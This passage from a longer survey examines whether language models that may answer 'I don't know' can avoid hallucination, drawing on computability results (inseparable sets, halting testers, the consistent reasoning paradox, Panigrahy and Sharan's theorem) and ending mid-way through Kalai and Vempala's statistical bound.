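All these guarantees depend on the true rule being one of those the learner started with. If it isn't, the learner can give false answers even where all the remaining rules agree.

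Suppose that the pass mark is 62, but a bug in the marking software also fails everyone who scores between 80 and 81, so the true rule is no longer a simple pass mark. There is a 37% chance that none of the 99 students in the data scored in that range. In that case, the learner answers "passed" for every new student in that range. It doesn't abstain on any of them, because every pass mark that fits the data gives the same false answer. If the data do include such a student, no pass mark fits, which at least reveals that one of the learner's assumptions is false.

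A mistake in the data can cause similar trouble by ruling out the true rule. Rivest and Sloan say they can modify their method to tolerate a small amount of noise, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

For a language model, the hard part is finding a suitable list of possible worlds. The list must be short enough for the remaining worlds to agree on many unseen questions, and it must be certain to include the real one. Such a list exists for arithmetic, but nobody has one for everything people ask chatbots. Bowen Xu would say there can't be one, because he assumes that an intelligent system has to cope with tasks nobody specified in advance and with a future that may not resemble the past. His example is an AI exploring an unfamiliar planet, where it can't assume that conditions are like those on Earth. Rivest and Sloan remark that someone who reasons from examples can never be completely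 certain of having learned correctly. Their learner can be certain only because they assume that the true rule is on its list.

El-Yaniv and Wiener left open what should replace perfect learning when that assumption fails. Their later paper, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, gives a partial answer. It describes a learner that does as well as the best rule on its list on the questions it answers, and shows that the learner declines a smaller share of questions as it sees more examples. But the best rule on the list may itself be wrong. In the exam example, the best simple pass mark is 62, and a learner that matched it would still tell students who scored between 80 and 81 that they had passed.

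## How much can such a model cover when some questions are undecidable?

A model can fail even if its builders know everything relevant about the world, so that only one ground truth is possible. There may be no program that can work out every answer from what they know. For example, a program's code and input completely determine whether it will eventually halt. But the question of whether a program halts is undecidable, meaning that no program can always answer it correctly, so a model that must reply yes or no is sometimes wrong.

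A model that can abstain need not be wrong. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes a tester for whether a program halts. It runs the program for up to 9^(9^*n*) steps, where *n* is the combined length of the program and its input. If the program stops within the limit, the tester replies "yes". If the program returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents and at the same point in its code, it will loop forever, so the tester replies "no". Otherwise it replies "I don't know". The limit is already about 2 × 10^77 steps when *n* is 2, so nobody could run this tester in practice. But it always halts and is never wrong, and it replies "I don't know" to a halting program only if that program runs for longer than the limit.

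### Two sets that no sound model can cover

A program is a piece of text, so we can give it its own code as input. Let *A* be the set of programs that output No when we do this, and let *B* be the set of programs that output Yes. Many programs are in neither set, because they output something else or run forever. Suppose we ask a model whether each program outputs No when given its own code. The right answer is yes for every program in *A* and no for every program in *B*.

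Suppose a model *F* always halts, outputs Yes for every program in *A* and No for every program in *B*. For all other programs, it can output Yes, No or Abstain. We use *F* to build another program, *G*, which runs *F* on any input it receives. *G* outputs Yes if *F* outputs Yes, and No if *F* outputs No or Abstain. *G* always halts because *F* does. Now we give *G* its own code.

| *F*'s output about *G* | *G*'s output on its own code | Set containing *G* | Output *F* should have given |
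|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | *B* | No |
| No | No | *A* | Yes |
| Abstain | No | *A* | Yes |

Every row contradicts what we assumed about *F*, so no such model exists. Logicians call *A* and *B* computably inseparable, which means that no program that always halts can decide membership in any set that contains all of *A* and none of *B*. A model that answered correctly on both *A* and *B* would decide such a set, namely the programs for which it outputs Yes.

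Imamura proves that no computable model that always halts can be sound and also cover both sets of such a pair. He presents this as an application of known results and does not claim a new theorem of computability theory.

The proof places no conditions on what *F* does outside *A* and *B*, so neither abstaining nor giving false answers there would help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls a version of this task the Consistent Guessing Problem in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*. The solver must accept programs that accept, reject programs that reject, and give either reply for programs that run forever. No program can do this, although Jessica Taylor (2024) shows in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* that the task is strictly easier than the halting problem.

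Anyone can find the right answer for any program in *A* or *B* by running it and waiting for its output. But a model that always halts has to stop waiting at some point, and no program can work out in every case how long to wait.

### Why running forever is different from "I don't know"

A procedure that is allowed to run forever can cover both *A* and *B*. It runs each program on the program's own code, answers yes if the output is No, and answers no if the output is Yes. It never gives a wrong answer, but it runs forever whenever the program does.

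For someone waiting for a reply, this is much worse than "I don't know", which ends the wait. After an hour of silence, they can't tell whether the answer will come in the next minute or never. They could set a time limit and count silence after it as an abstention, but the model with that limit would always halt, so the theorem would apply to it. For any computable rule for setting the limit, some programs in *A* or *B* will take longer.

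The loss can be small as a share of all questions, though. Suppose a procedure is never wrong and eventually answers at least 90% of the questions of each length, but runs forever on the rest. We can turn it into a model that always halts. When someone asks a question 20 characters long, the model runs the procedure on every question of that length in parallel and stops once 90% of them have answers. If the user's question is one of those answered, the model gives that answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

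Astor, Hirschfeldt and Jockusch (2018), in *Dense Computability, Upper Cones, and Minimal Pairs*, prove a general version of this. If a procedure that may run forever is never wrong and answers a certain share of questions in the long run, then for any margin, however small, some sound model that always halts comes within that margin of the same share, though perhaps none can match it exactly. Jockusch and Schupp (2010), in *Generic Computability, Turing Degrees, and Asymptotic Density*, construct a family of questions on which a never-wrong procedure that may run forever answers a share approaching 100% as the questions get larger, but no sound model that always halts can do the same. One such model might reach 99% and another 99.9%, but each keeps declining some fixed share.

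Imamura also extends his theorem to procedures that may run forever, which requires a harder pair of sets. We define *A* and *B* as before, but for programs that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. No ordinary procedure can be sound and cover both sets, even if it is allowed to run forever. If one could, we could build a model that uses the oracle to check whether the procedure will halt on each question, and abstains if it won't. That model would always halt and cover both sets. But we could then build a *G* that can also consult the oracle, and reach the same contradiction as before. The construction can continue with a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that use the first oracle, and so on without end.

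### Proofs with a time limit

Imamura applies the theorem to mathematical statements. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of proof, and a program can check whether any proposed proof follows them. Peano arithmetic, for example, is a theory about adding and multiplying whole numbers. It proves some statements, refutes others (proves them false), and, if it is consistent, leaves some unsettled. We might hope for a model that answers yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, and abstains on the rest.

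No program that always halts can cover every statement that Peano arithmetic proves or refutes. If a program outputs No when given its own code, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, because the proof only has to go through the steps of the computation. If the program outputs Yes, Peano arithmetic can likewise refute the claim that it outputs No. So a model that covered all these statements could also cover *A* and *B*, which is impossible.

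Suppose a program checks every possible proof in Peano arithmetic up to some maximum length. It replies "yes" if it finds a proof of the statement, "no" if it finds a proof that the statement is false, and "I don't know" if it finds neither. Raising the maximum lets it answer more questions. The maximum can also depend on the statement, so a statement of *n* symbols might get a search through all proofs of up to 9^(9^*n*) symbols. But if some computable formula always set the maximum high enough, the program would answer correctly for every provable or refutable statement and still always halt, which no program can do. So for every such formula, Peano arithmetic can prove or refute some statement only with a proof longer than the formula allows.

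The search is reliable about what the theory proves, but a proof guarantees truth only if the theory is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. A consistent theory, meaning one free of contradictions, can still prove false statements. In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson takes a consistent theory *T* and adds the false axiom that *T* is inconsistent. The new theory is still consistent, because otherwise *T* could prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible for a consistent theory of this strength. But if we asked a model that searched for proofs in the new theory whether *T* contains a contradiction, it would find a valid proof and answer yes, which would be a hallucination.

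In some parts of mathematics, a model never needs to abstain. One is Presburger arithmetic, which includes addition of whole numbers but not multiplication. It can express the statement that every whole number is either twice some whole number or one more than that, since doubling a number means adding it to itself. An algorithm can correctly decide every statement in it. One could add this algorithm to the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe, and the system would still never hallucinate. But as Imamura points out, the existence of such an algorithm does not establish whether a deployed language model will answer these questions correctly.

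### One more correct answer

Suppose *F* always halts and is sound, but does not necessarily cover *A* and *B*. According to the table, *F* would be wrong if it answered either Yes or No about *G*, so it must abstain. *G* then outputs No, which means the right answer about *G* is yes. Anyone who knows that *F* is sound can work this out, although *F* itself abstains.

We can therefore improve *F* by adding the answer for *G* as a special case. The new model is still sound, and it answers one more question. But we can build another *G* from the new model, which it has to abstain on. We can always add another answer in this way, so there is no best sound model for this kind of question.

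Valmari makes a similar argument about halting. Every sound tester declines infinitely many questions, but for any program that one tester declines, another sound tester has the right answer stored. As with unrecorded birthdays, we may not know which tester that is.

Formal theories can grow in the same way. Aaronson's *What Alan T. did for his PhD* describes a program that goes through all the proofs in a theory and halts if it finds a proof that 0=1. If the theory is consistent, the program runs forever, but the theory can't prove that it does. Adding the axiom that the theory is consistent gives a larger theory that can prove this. But if the larger theory is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency either, so it can't prove that the same kind of program, run on its own proofs, never halts.

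### How many questions are left out?

Imamura's theorem shows that a sound model must leave some questions unanswered, but it doesn't show how many. Imamura describes it as a worst-case result that does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate, assess their calibration or compare ways of deciding when to abstain. Undecidability also doesn't explain errors such as a chatbot getting someone's birthday wrong.

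The share of questions that a sound model has to decline depends heavily on how we write the questions down. Jockusch and Schupp show that the hard cases of any undecidable question about whole numbers can be made extremely rare. We can write the number *n* as a string of *n* zeros, mix these strings in with all the other strings of zeros and ones, and make "no" the right answer for every string that contains a one. A program that answers "no" to those strings and abstains on the rest is sound. At length 20, it answers all but one of the 1,048,576 strings, but it doesn't answer any of the original questions. Jockusch and Schupp also do the reverse, spreading each original question over a fixed share of all strings, so that no sound procedure can answer a share that approaches 100%.

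*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) shows something similar for the halting problem itself. Hamkins and Miasnikov study Turing machines, simple idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, which in their version has a left end but no right end. The machine starts at the left end, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off and the computation stops. They count this as not halting, because the machine never reaches its official halt state.

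A Turing machine's next move depends on its current internal state and the symbol it is reading. About half of all possible programs fall off the tape on their first move. A program with many states usually enters a new one at each of its early steps, and across all possible programs, the new state's instructions are equally likely to send the machine left or right. The machine therefore moves like a random walk, which eventually falls off the end with probability 1. A tester can run a program with *n* states for at most *n* steps, answer if the program halts or falls off before repeating a state, and otherwise abstain. As *n* grows, the share of programs that this tester answers approaches 100%.

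Hardly any of these programs do anything useful before they crash. The argument also fails if the tape is endless in both directions, because the machine then has no end to fall off. For that case, Hamkins and Miasnikov prove only that a sound tester can answer about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction leading to the halt state. A program with *n* states has 2*n* instructions, each of which can lead to any of the *n* states or to the halt state, so the share of programs with no instruction leading to the halt state is (*n*/(*n*+1))^(2*n*), which approaches 1/*e*², or about 13.5%, as *n* grows. In *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (2015), Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen describe it as still open whether a tester could answer nearly all programs with a two-way tape.

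Valmari calls results like the one for the one-way tape "an anomaly stealing the result". He invents a language, SpaciousC++, in which a program halts immediately unless the first half of its text consists of spaces. A tester for this language can answer nearly every question by checking for the spaces, but this doesn't help with ordinary C++ programs.

He proves that, for questions about C++ programs without comments, paired with inputs, the share a sound tester declines does not approach zero as the programs and inputs get longer. But the guaranteed share is tiny. For each tester, his proof builds a program that contains the tester. If that program is *k* bytes long, the tester must decline at least one in 256^(*k*+1) of all sufficiently long questions, which is roughly one in 10^2411 when *k* is 1,000. The true share could be much larger, but the theorem does not rule out a tester that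 abstains too rarely for anyone to notice.

### When guessing is almost always right

For some questions, a sound model can answer almost nothing, while a model that always guesses is hardly ever wrong. Bienvenu and colleagues give an example based on compression. The question is whether a given string of zeros and ones can be printed by a program less than half its length in bits, written in a fixed programming language. For a 100-bit string, the program must be shorter than 50 bits. There are fewer than 2^50 such programs but 2^100 strings, so the answer is yes for fewer than one string in 10^15, and a model that always says no is wrong only about those.

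When asked whether a string has a program less than half its length, a sound model can answer no for only finitely many strings. Suppose a sound model answered no for infinitely many, and its code were 100,000 bits long. We could then write a program that runs the model on string after string until it answers no for one longer than a million bits, and prints that string. Apart from the model's code, the program needs only a few instructions and the number one million, so it is much shorter than 500,000 bits. The string therefore has a program less than half its length, so the model's answer was wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is sound. For a model with longer code, the same argument works with a large enough number in place of a million.

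The sound model can still answer yes whenever it finds a short enough program, but the fraction of strings with such programs falls towards zero as length increases. Its coverage therefore falls towards zero, as does the error rate of the model that always answers no. Letting the sound model run forever wouldn't help, because the same argument applies.

Jockusch and Schupp call a question coarsely computable if some program always answers it and the share of wrong answers shrinks to zero. They call it generically computable if some program is never wrong and the share of cases on which it runs forever shrinks to zero. The compression question is coarsely but not generically computable. Jockusch and Schupp also construct a question that is generically but not coarsely computable, so neither standard implies the other.

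### Counting the questions that people ask

These results mostly give equal weight to every program or string of a given size, but users don't choose their questions that way. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) surveys a field that instead weights each question by how likely it is to come up. It concentrates on problems such as satisfiability, which a program can always solve given enough time, but perhaps not quickly.

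An errorless heuristic algorithm outputs either the right answer or a failure symbol, and its probability of failing on a random question is at most some number δ. Such an algorithm is sound, and its coverage, weighted by how often each question comes up, is at least 1 − δ. A program that tries a million assignments for a logical formula and then gives up is also sound, but its coverage depends on which formulas people give it.

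In an errorless heuristic scheme, the user chooses δ. Lowering δ from 10% to 1% makes the algorithm abstain less often but may make it slower. Its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of *n*/δ, where *n* is the size of the questions. Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a problem has such a scheme exactly when some algorithm always solves it correctly and is fast on average, which allows very long running times if they are rare enough.

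One half of the proof runs the algorithm that is always right under a time limit, with the failure symbol as the output if time runs out. The other half starts with the scheme and runs it with δ set to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer. So for these problems a rare "I don't know" can be exchanged for a rare long wait, but with the halting problem the wait might never end.

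Bogdanov and Trevisan also consider algorithms that may give wrong answers with probability at most δ. Any errorless algorithm becomes one of these if it guesses instead of outputting the failure symbol. Converting an algorithm that sometimes errs into an errorless one is harder, because it may give no sign of which answers are wrong.

How well these algorithms perform depends on how the questions are chosen. Bogdanov and Trevisan describe a way of choosing questions at random that makes doing well on average as hard as solving the worst case. If an algorithm did well on average on satisfiability questions chosen this way, there would also be a fast algorithm that solved satisfiability correctly every time.

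## Can it also handle rephrased questions, be trusted and match people?

A model that is never wrong might answer a question but abstain on a rephrased version of it. It might also fail to solve problems that its users can solve. Two papers examine whether a system allowed from the start to reply "I don't know" can avoid these shortcomings.

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) study what they call consistent reasoning, which means answering a problem correctly however it is worded. In one of their examples, John is 178 cm tall and Lisa is 179 cm, and a person asked who is taller will answer Lisa whichever name comes first. They argue that an AI with human-level intelligence must also reason consistently, because otherwise it would fail the Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer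 from a person by exchanging written messages with both. But their theorem is about a much stranger kind of rewording.

### One problem, many programs

Suppose a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second. The doctor can deliver the dose fastest by using only the second treatment, for 2 seconds. If both treatments delivered 1/2 per second, any way of dividing the 2 seconds between them would be equally good.

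The question could also describe each rate with a program instead of writing it out. In a definition that goes back to Turing, a program describes a number if, for every whole number *n*, it outputs a fraction within 1/2^*n* of that number. Many programs describe the same number. For example, one program for 1/2 might always output 0.5, while another outputs 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on. Swapping one for the other rewords the question without changing the problem.

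Bastounis and colleagues use a collection of problems in which at least one rate is exactly 1/2 and neither exceeds it. The only difficulty is finding out which treatment is faster. A system can do this by computing both rates more and more precisely. Suppose it computes each to within 1/1,024 and gets 0.500 and 0.497. The gap of 0.003 is larger than the two possible errors combined, about 0.002, so the first treatment must be faster. But if the rates are equal, the gap never exceeds the combined possible error, and the system computes forever.

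### Where the specialist succeeds and the generalist fails

Part I of the five-part paradox is about a specialist. If someone picks exactly one sentence to describe each problem, some system answers all of those sentences correctly. Given any other sentence, it may run forever but never gives a wrong answer.

Comparing the rates works for every problem except the one in which they are equal. The list contains only one sentence for that problem, so the builder can store an answer to it. Storing answers no longer works once the system has to accept every phrasing, because infinitely many pairs of programs describe two equal rates and no program can recognise them all.

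According to part II, any system that accepts every phrasing and always gives a definite answer is wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. The proof is another diagonal argument. We write a question in which the program for each rate contains the system's own code and runs the system on that same question. When asked for a rate to precision *n*, the program runs the system for *n* steps. If the system has not answered by then, the program outputs 1/2. If it answered after *t* steps, one of the rates is very slightly lower than 1/2.

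| System's answer | Rate of treatment 1 | Rate of treatment 2 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only treatment 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 − 1/4^*t* | Only treatment 1 |
| Anything else | 1/2 − 1/4^*t* | 1/2 | Only treatment 2 |

The system is wrong in both rows. The programs did not break the rules by outputting 1/2 earlier, because the reduction is smaller than the error allowed at that point.

The question is not much longer than the system's code. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that in the programming language MATLAB it is at most 3,300 characters longer, and that another 12 characters are enough to write a trillion different questions that the system gets wrong.

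If the system replies "I don't know", it is not wrong. But that reply falls under "anything else" in the table, so treatment 2 is faster and the system has declined a question with exactly one correct answer. So every sound system that always halts must decline some question like this. In terms of Imamura's theorem, the sentences in which treatment 1 is faster are inseparable from those in which treatment 2 is faster. When the rates are equal, either treatment is a correct answer, so the task has the same form as Aaronson's Consistent Guessing Problem. Bastounis and colleagues likewise find that their problems are strictly easier than the halting problem.

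### Checking and explaining the answers

Part III rules out a perfect checker for the system's mistakes. Any checker that always gives a verdict is wrong about infinitely many questions, even if someone gives it a correct answer to each. A correct answer is not enough because some questions have several. Suppose the system answers "treatment 1" and the checker is given the correct answer "treatment 2". If the rates are equal, the system is right too, but if treatment 2 is very slightly faster, the system is wrong. The checker cannot always tell which is the case.

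Letting the checker toss coins does not help. If, for every question in a set, a coin-tossing checker gives the right verdict with probability above 1/2, we can build an ordinary checker that is right about all of them. The ordinary checker works through the possible sequences of coin tosses and adds up the probability of each verdict until one total passes 1/2. Since no ordinary checker is right about every question in the collection, no coin-tossing checker can be right with probability above 1/2 on every one of them.

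Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI cannot be "almost sure", and that it either knows it is right or can do no better than a coin toss. That goes further than the theorem. The probability in the theorem comes from the checker's random choices on one fixed question, and the theorem only requires that the checker fail on some questions. When people say they are 95% sure, they usually mean that about 95% of the claims they make with that confidence are true. A checker that fails on some questions could still be right about 95%, or even 99.9%, of the questions people ask.

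Part IV concerns explanations. Bastounis and colleagues count an explanation as correct only if it amounts to a proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics. They show that a system can be right about every sentence on a list, with one sentence for each problem, even though nobody can prove from ZFC that one of its answers is correct. (They assume that ZFC does not prove false statements of a certain simple kind.)

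We can construct a question like this by having the programs that compute the two rates search through all proofs from ZFC. The first time they find a proof that either treatment is a correct answer, they lower that treatment's rate slightly, which makes the answer wrong. Such a proof would lead to a contradiction, so if ZFC is consistent, the search never finds one. Both rates are then exactly 1/2 and both answers are correct, but a system that gives either answer can't prove from ZFC that it is correct.

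### A system that takes a time limit

Part V describes a system that handles every phrasing and is never wrong. The user gives it a question and a time limit. The system computes the two rates more and more precisely, and if the gap becomes large enough before time runs out, it gives the answer with a proof. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". It will answer whenever the rates differ and the user allows enough time, but if they are equal it always abstains, even though either treatment would be correct.

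The user has to choose a limit. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no sound system without one can both answer every question in which the rates differ and abstain on every question in which they are equal. A program that could calculate a long enough limit from each question would give us such a system, so no program can do this.

If the system has a ten-minute limit, it might answer one phrasing of a problem and abstain on another that contains slower programs. Bastounis and colleagues still count it as consistent, because their definition only requires a system that is right about one phrasing to either be right about the others or abstain on them. Every sound system that always halts already meets this definition.

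A stricter definition would require the same reply to every phrasing of a problem. A sound system can also meet this requirement for the treatment problems. Suppose it answers only if the rates differ by more than √2/1,000, or about 0.0014, and abstains otherwise. Both rates are ratios of whole numbers, so their difference is too. √2/1,000 is not such a ratio, so the difference can never exactly equal it. The system can therefore compute the rates more and more precisely until it knows whether the difference is above or below the cutoff. It always halts, is never wrong, treats all phrasings alike, and abstains only when the two treatments are almost equally fast.

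### The "I don't know" function

Bastounis and colleagues say an AI can be trustworthy and consistent only by "implicitly computing" the "I don't know" function, which they say modern AI lacks. They define this function only for systems that are never wrong. It is 1 for each question the system answers and 0 for each question on which it abstains. If the system takes a time limit, 1 means it answers when the limit is long enough, and 0 means it abstains under every limit. A system that answers under one limit must answer correctly under every longer one.

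The function therefore shows the system's coverage. For the treatment system, it is 1 when the rates differ and 0 when they are equal. For the database with a calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe, it is 1 for stored questions and well-formed sums. For a system that always abstains, it is 0 everywhere.

Every system that is never wrong has such a function, because the function only describes when the system answers. The more informative result is about which functions are possible. Without a time limit, a trustworthy system with a given function exists exactly when two conditions hold:

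- Some program can compute the function's value for every question.
- Some program gives a correct answer to every question for which the value is 1.

With a time limit, the first condition is weaker. A program must eventually confirm each value of 1, but it doesn't have to confirm values of 0. The treatment problems fit this condition, because enough computing will show that two rates differ if they do, but may never show that they are equal.

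A chatbot that often abstains but is occasionally wrong has no "I don't know" function in this sense, and abstaining a little more often would not give it one. Bastounis and colleagues suggest working on one kind of question at a time. A chatbot could pass treatment questions to the system from part V, as long as the user's prompt identified them. It would then be reliable on those questions, though not on others. The calculator in Kalai and colleagues' example plays the same role for sums.

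### Does the paradox apply to ordinary paraphrase?

The questions about Lisa and John give both heights, so a system that understands either wording only has to compare 178 with 179, which takes a few steps. The hard questions in the theorem encode their numbers in programs, and finding out which is larger may take arbitrarily long.

The theorem cannot apply to any kind of rewording that a program can list. Suppose a program could list every phrasing of every treatment problem, along with the problem that each one describes. A system could then search the list until it reached the user's sentence, and solve the problem given there. It would always halt and always be right, which is impossible by part II. So no program can list all the phrasings in the theorem. By contrast, a program can list every rewording that a set of grammatical rules and a dictionary can produce, such as "What is the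 time?" for "Tell me the time!"

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, interprets the paradox as a result about paraphrase and describes the phrasings of each task as "computably enumerable", meaning that a program can list them. But if a program could do that for every problem, the paradox would disappear. Ravikumar is more careful about applying the theorem, and does not apply it directly to current language models because the paper does not claim that they reason consistently in the required sense. It also does not treat practical methods, such as abstaining when confidence is low, as versions of the "I don't know" function.

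Bastounis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They point out that a system can sometimes answer without knowing which number a program describes. For example, if a question says that the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times that number, the answer is zero whatever the program does. They also prove that solving their problems is strictly easier than identifying the numbers. The difficulty therefore goes beyond recognising equivalent sentences, but it still arises only because the sentences contain programs.

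They also argue that an AI could not escape the proof by refusing long questions. A person can scroll through any number of zeros and report that the last digit is 1, so an AI with a length limit would fail to match people on that task. But this doesn't show that people would ever ask the questions in the proof, which contain the part of the system's own code that handles arithmetic. Bastounis and colleagues show ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced answering one treatment question correctly and another incorrectly. Those errors don't test the theorem, because a chatbot can make mistakes on questions that a simple program would get right.

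### A program that halts because the system abstains

When a system abstains on the question built from its own code, treatment 2 is faster, and anyone who sees it abstain can work this out. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, build a theorem on this kind of advantage. They use three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it is sound, so it may abstain. If the system behaves randomly, every answer it has any chance of giving must be correct.
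- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. Their reasons could come from proofs, tests or both, and they could be mistaken.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level all at once.

They use the problem of checking whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let *A* be a system that checks programs and always halts. We write a program that runs *A* to check whether the program itself is well-behaved. The program loops forever if *A* answers "well-behaved" and halts at once if *A* gives any other answer.

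As with *F* and *G* in the proof about inseparable sets, either definite answer would be wrong. An accurate *A* must therefore abstain, which makes the program stop. Anyone who assumes that *A* is accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that the program is well-behaved, but *A* would be wrong if it gave that answer.

### Systems that run forever or behave randomly

This proof fails if *A* might run forever, because the program would then wait forever for a reply. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this problem by using execution traces, which are complete records of the steps a system takes on a question. Checking a trace always takes finite time, even if the system sometimes runs forever.

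Their general program takes another program, *P*, and a supposed trace, *T*. It checks whether *T* is a valid record of *A* examining *P* and answering "well-behaved". If not, it stops. If so, and if *P* can take the pair (*P*, *T*) as input, it runs *P* on that pair and returns the result with "Not" in front.

If *A* is accurate, the general program always halts, because it runs *P* only after seeing a valid record of *A* calling *P* well-behaved, and in that case *P* does halt. But *A* can never call the general program well-behaved. If it did, we could give the general program its own code and the record of that answer. The program would then have to return its own output with "Not" in front. No output can equal itself with an extra word added, so the program would never finish, and *A* would have been wrong. The argument also covers a system that behaves randomly, because if *A* had even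 a tiny chance of answering "well-behaved", some valid record would end with that answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning, finding a path through a network, and checking whether a program is harmful. In the last case, the proof uses a program that behaves harmfully if the system calls it harmless.

The result about networks is unusual because a finite search would settle every question in it. It comes from asking whether a program halts within *T* steps. We write a program that halts as soon as *A* answers that it won't halt in time, and otherwise loops forever. An accurate *A* can't give that answer quickly, because the program would then halt in time, and it can't give the opposite answer, because the program would then loop forever. So if *A* runs for slightly fewer than *T* steps, it has to abstain. If *T* is a trillion, *A* needs about a trillion steps to settle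 the question, while a person who trusts *A* can settle it with a proof a few lines long.

### The calibrated version

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a less demanding standard than accuracy, which is that a system be roughly calibrated. Suppose *A* always halts but behaves randomly, and answers "halts" for a certain program 70% of the time. Under their definition, *A* is roughly calibrated only if that program halts with a probability between 45% and 95%, which is within 25 percentage points of 70%. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt". Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy across many questions, but this definition applies to each program separately.

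Their program runs *A* on the program's own code many times to estimate whether *A* answers "halts" more than half the time. If it seems to, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. The estimate has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, unless *A* answers "halts" exactly half the time, in which case the program will probably keep testing forever.

| How often *A* answers "halts" | How often the program halts | How often it should halt if *A* is calibrated |
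|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | At most 1% | More than 25% |
| Exactly half the time | At most 10% | At least 25% |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | At least 99% | Less than 75% |
| Never | At least 99% | No requirement |

Only the last row is possible for a calibrated system. *A* therefore never answers "halts" for a program that is almost certain to halt. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that *A* always abstains, but this doesn't quite follow from their definition. The program fails to halt up to 1% of the time, so the 25-point margin would let *A* answer "does not halt" about a quarter of the time. This gap doesn't affect the main point that *A* cannot give the answer that is almost certainly right.

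### What does the human know that the system doesn't?

A person can prove only that if *A* is accurate, the program is well-behaved, and *A* could prove this too. To conclude that the program is well-behaved, the person must also assume that *A* is accurate. *A* can't safely act on that assumption, because if it called the program well-behaved, the program would loop and *A* would be wrong. So the person needs a premise that *A* can't safely use, but no method of reasoning that *A* lacks.

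If the premise is false, people may be wrong too. Suppose they trust *A*, but it is inaccurate and calls the program well-behaved. The program then loops forever, while they believe they have proved that it halts.

For the simple version of the program, a person does not need to trust *A*, though doing so would save them time. The program takes no input, so they can run it and watch it stop. For the general version, they would have to know that the program halts on every possible input, which no number of test runs can establish.

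An accurate system that nobody trusts escapes the theorem. But if one person started to trust it, that person could prove something the system can't, and it would fall below human level without having changed. This is an odd property for a measure of ability. It arises because human-level reasoning is defined by what people can prove, and their proofs are allowed to rest on what they believe about the system.

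The definition is also strict, because one failure is enough to disqualify a system. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it by comparing the program to a chess position. They argue that if most players could easily solve a position that a supposedly human-level system could not, the system would be missing some part of human thinking. But their program is built to defeat one particular system, whereas a chess position is the same for every player. A different accurate system could have the right answer to the program stored.

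The same argument applies to people. Suppose a lamp turns on unless Alice predicts that it will. If Alice is never wrong, she can't predict that it will turn on, so it does. Bob, who trusts Alice, can predict this correctly. By the same standard, Alice would fall short of human-level reasoning, but this doesn't show that Bob is cleverer. The theorem shows that an outsider has an advantage over whoever the question is about, and that outsider could be another machine.

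Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that supplying the missing answer only produces a new system, for which one can write a new program. They speculate that programs that call the same system that is checking them may become plausible as AI systems take on more general tasks. For example, a coding assistant might have to check software that uses the same assistant.

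### The comparison with Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, in 1989, used Gödel's work to argue that no machine can match the human mind. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system capable of enough arithmetic, there is a true statement it cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that humans can see that this statement is true, and so have mathematical insights that no Turing machine can have.

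A common objection is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to capture all of a person's reasoning, that person would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan note that critics say humans can't be certain of this.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are claiming only that an accurate system must fail on some problem that people who trust it can solve, not that humans can outdo every machine. Lucas and Penrose need people to see that a system is reliable, whereas Panigrahy and Sharan assume that people believe it is. This assumption protects their theorem from the usual objection, but it also means the theorem doesn't support the conclusion Lucas and Penrose wanted.

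The theorem would hold even if human reasoning were a program. A person who trusts *A* would then be like the larger theory in Aaronson's example, which can prove that the smaller theory is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. Similarly, someone could write a program that did the opposite of whatever this person predicted, and the person would have to abstain on it.

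## Does abstention escape the statistical lower bound for pretrained models?

Language models also get simple facts wrong, such as people's birthdays, and Kalai and Vempala have a statistical explanation. A model that closely imitates its training text will make factual claims roughly as often as the text does, even about people it knows nothing about, and this puts a lower bound on its error rate. A model can escape the bound by abstaining, but it then imitates the text less closely.

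### Facts that appear only once

Suppose a model trains on a large sample of posts about what people had for lunch. To estimate how many future posts will report a fact that isn't in the sample, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the posts in the sample whose fact appears only once. If we pick a post at random and pretend it is new, its fact is missing from the rest of the sample exactly when that fact appears only once. So if half the posts report a fact that no other post does, about half of future posts will report something new.

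A model with good generative calibration, meaning that its output matches these frequencies, must also make lunch claims that aren't in its data about half the time. It can't tell which of those claims are true, and far more of the possible claims are false, so nearly all the new ones it makes will be false. Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

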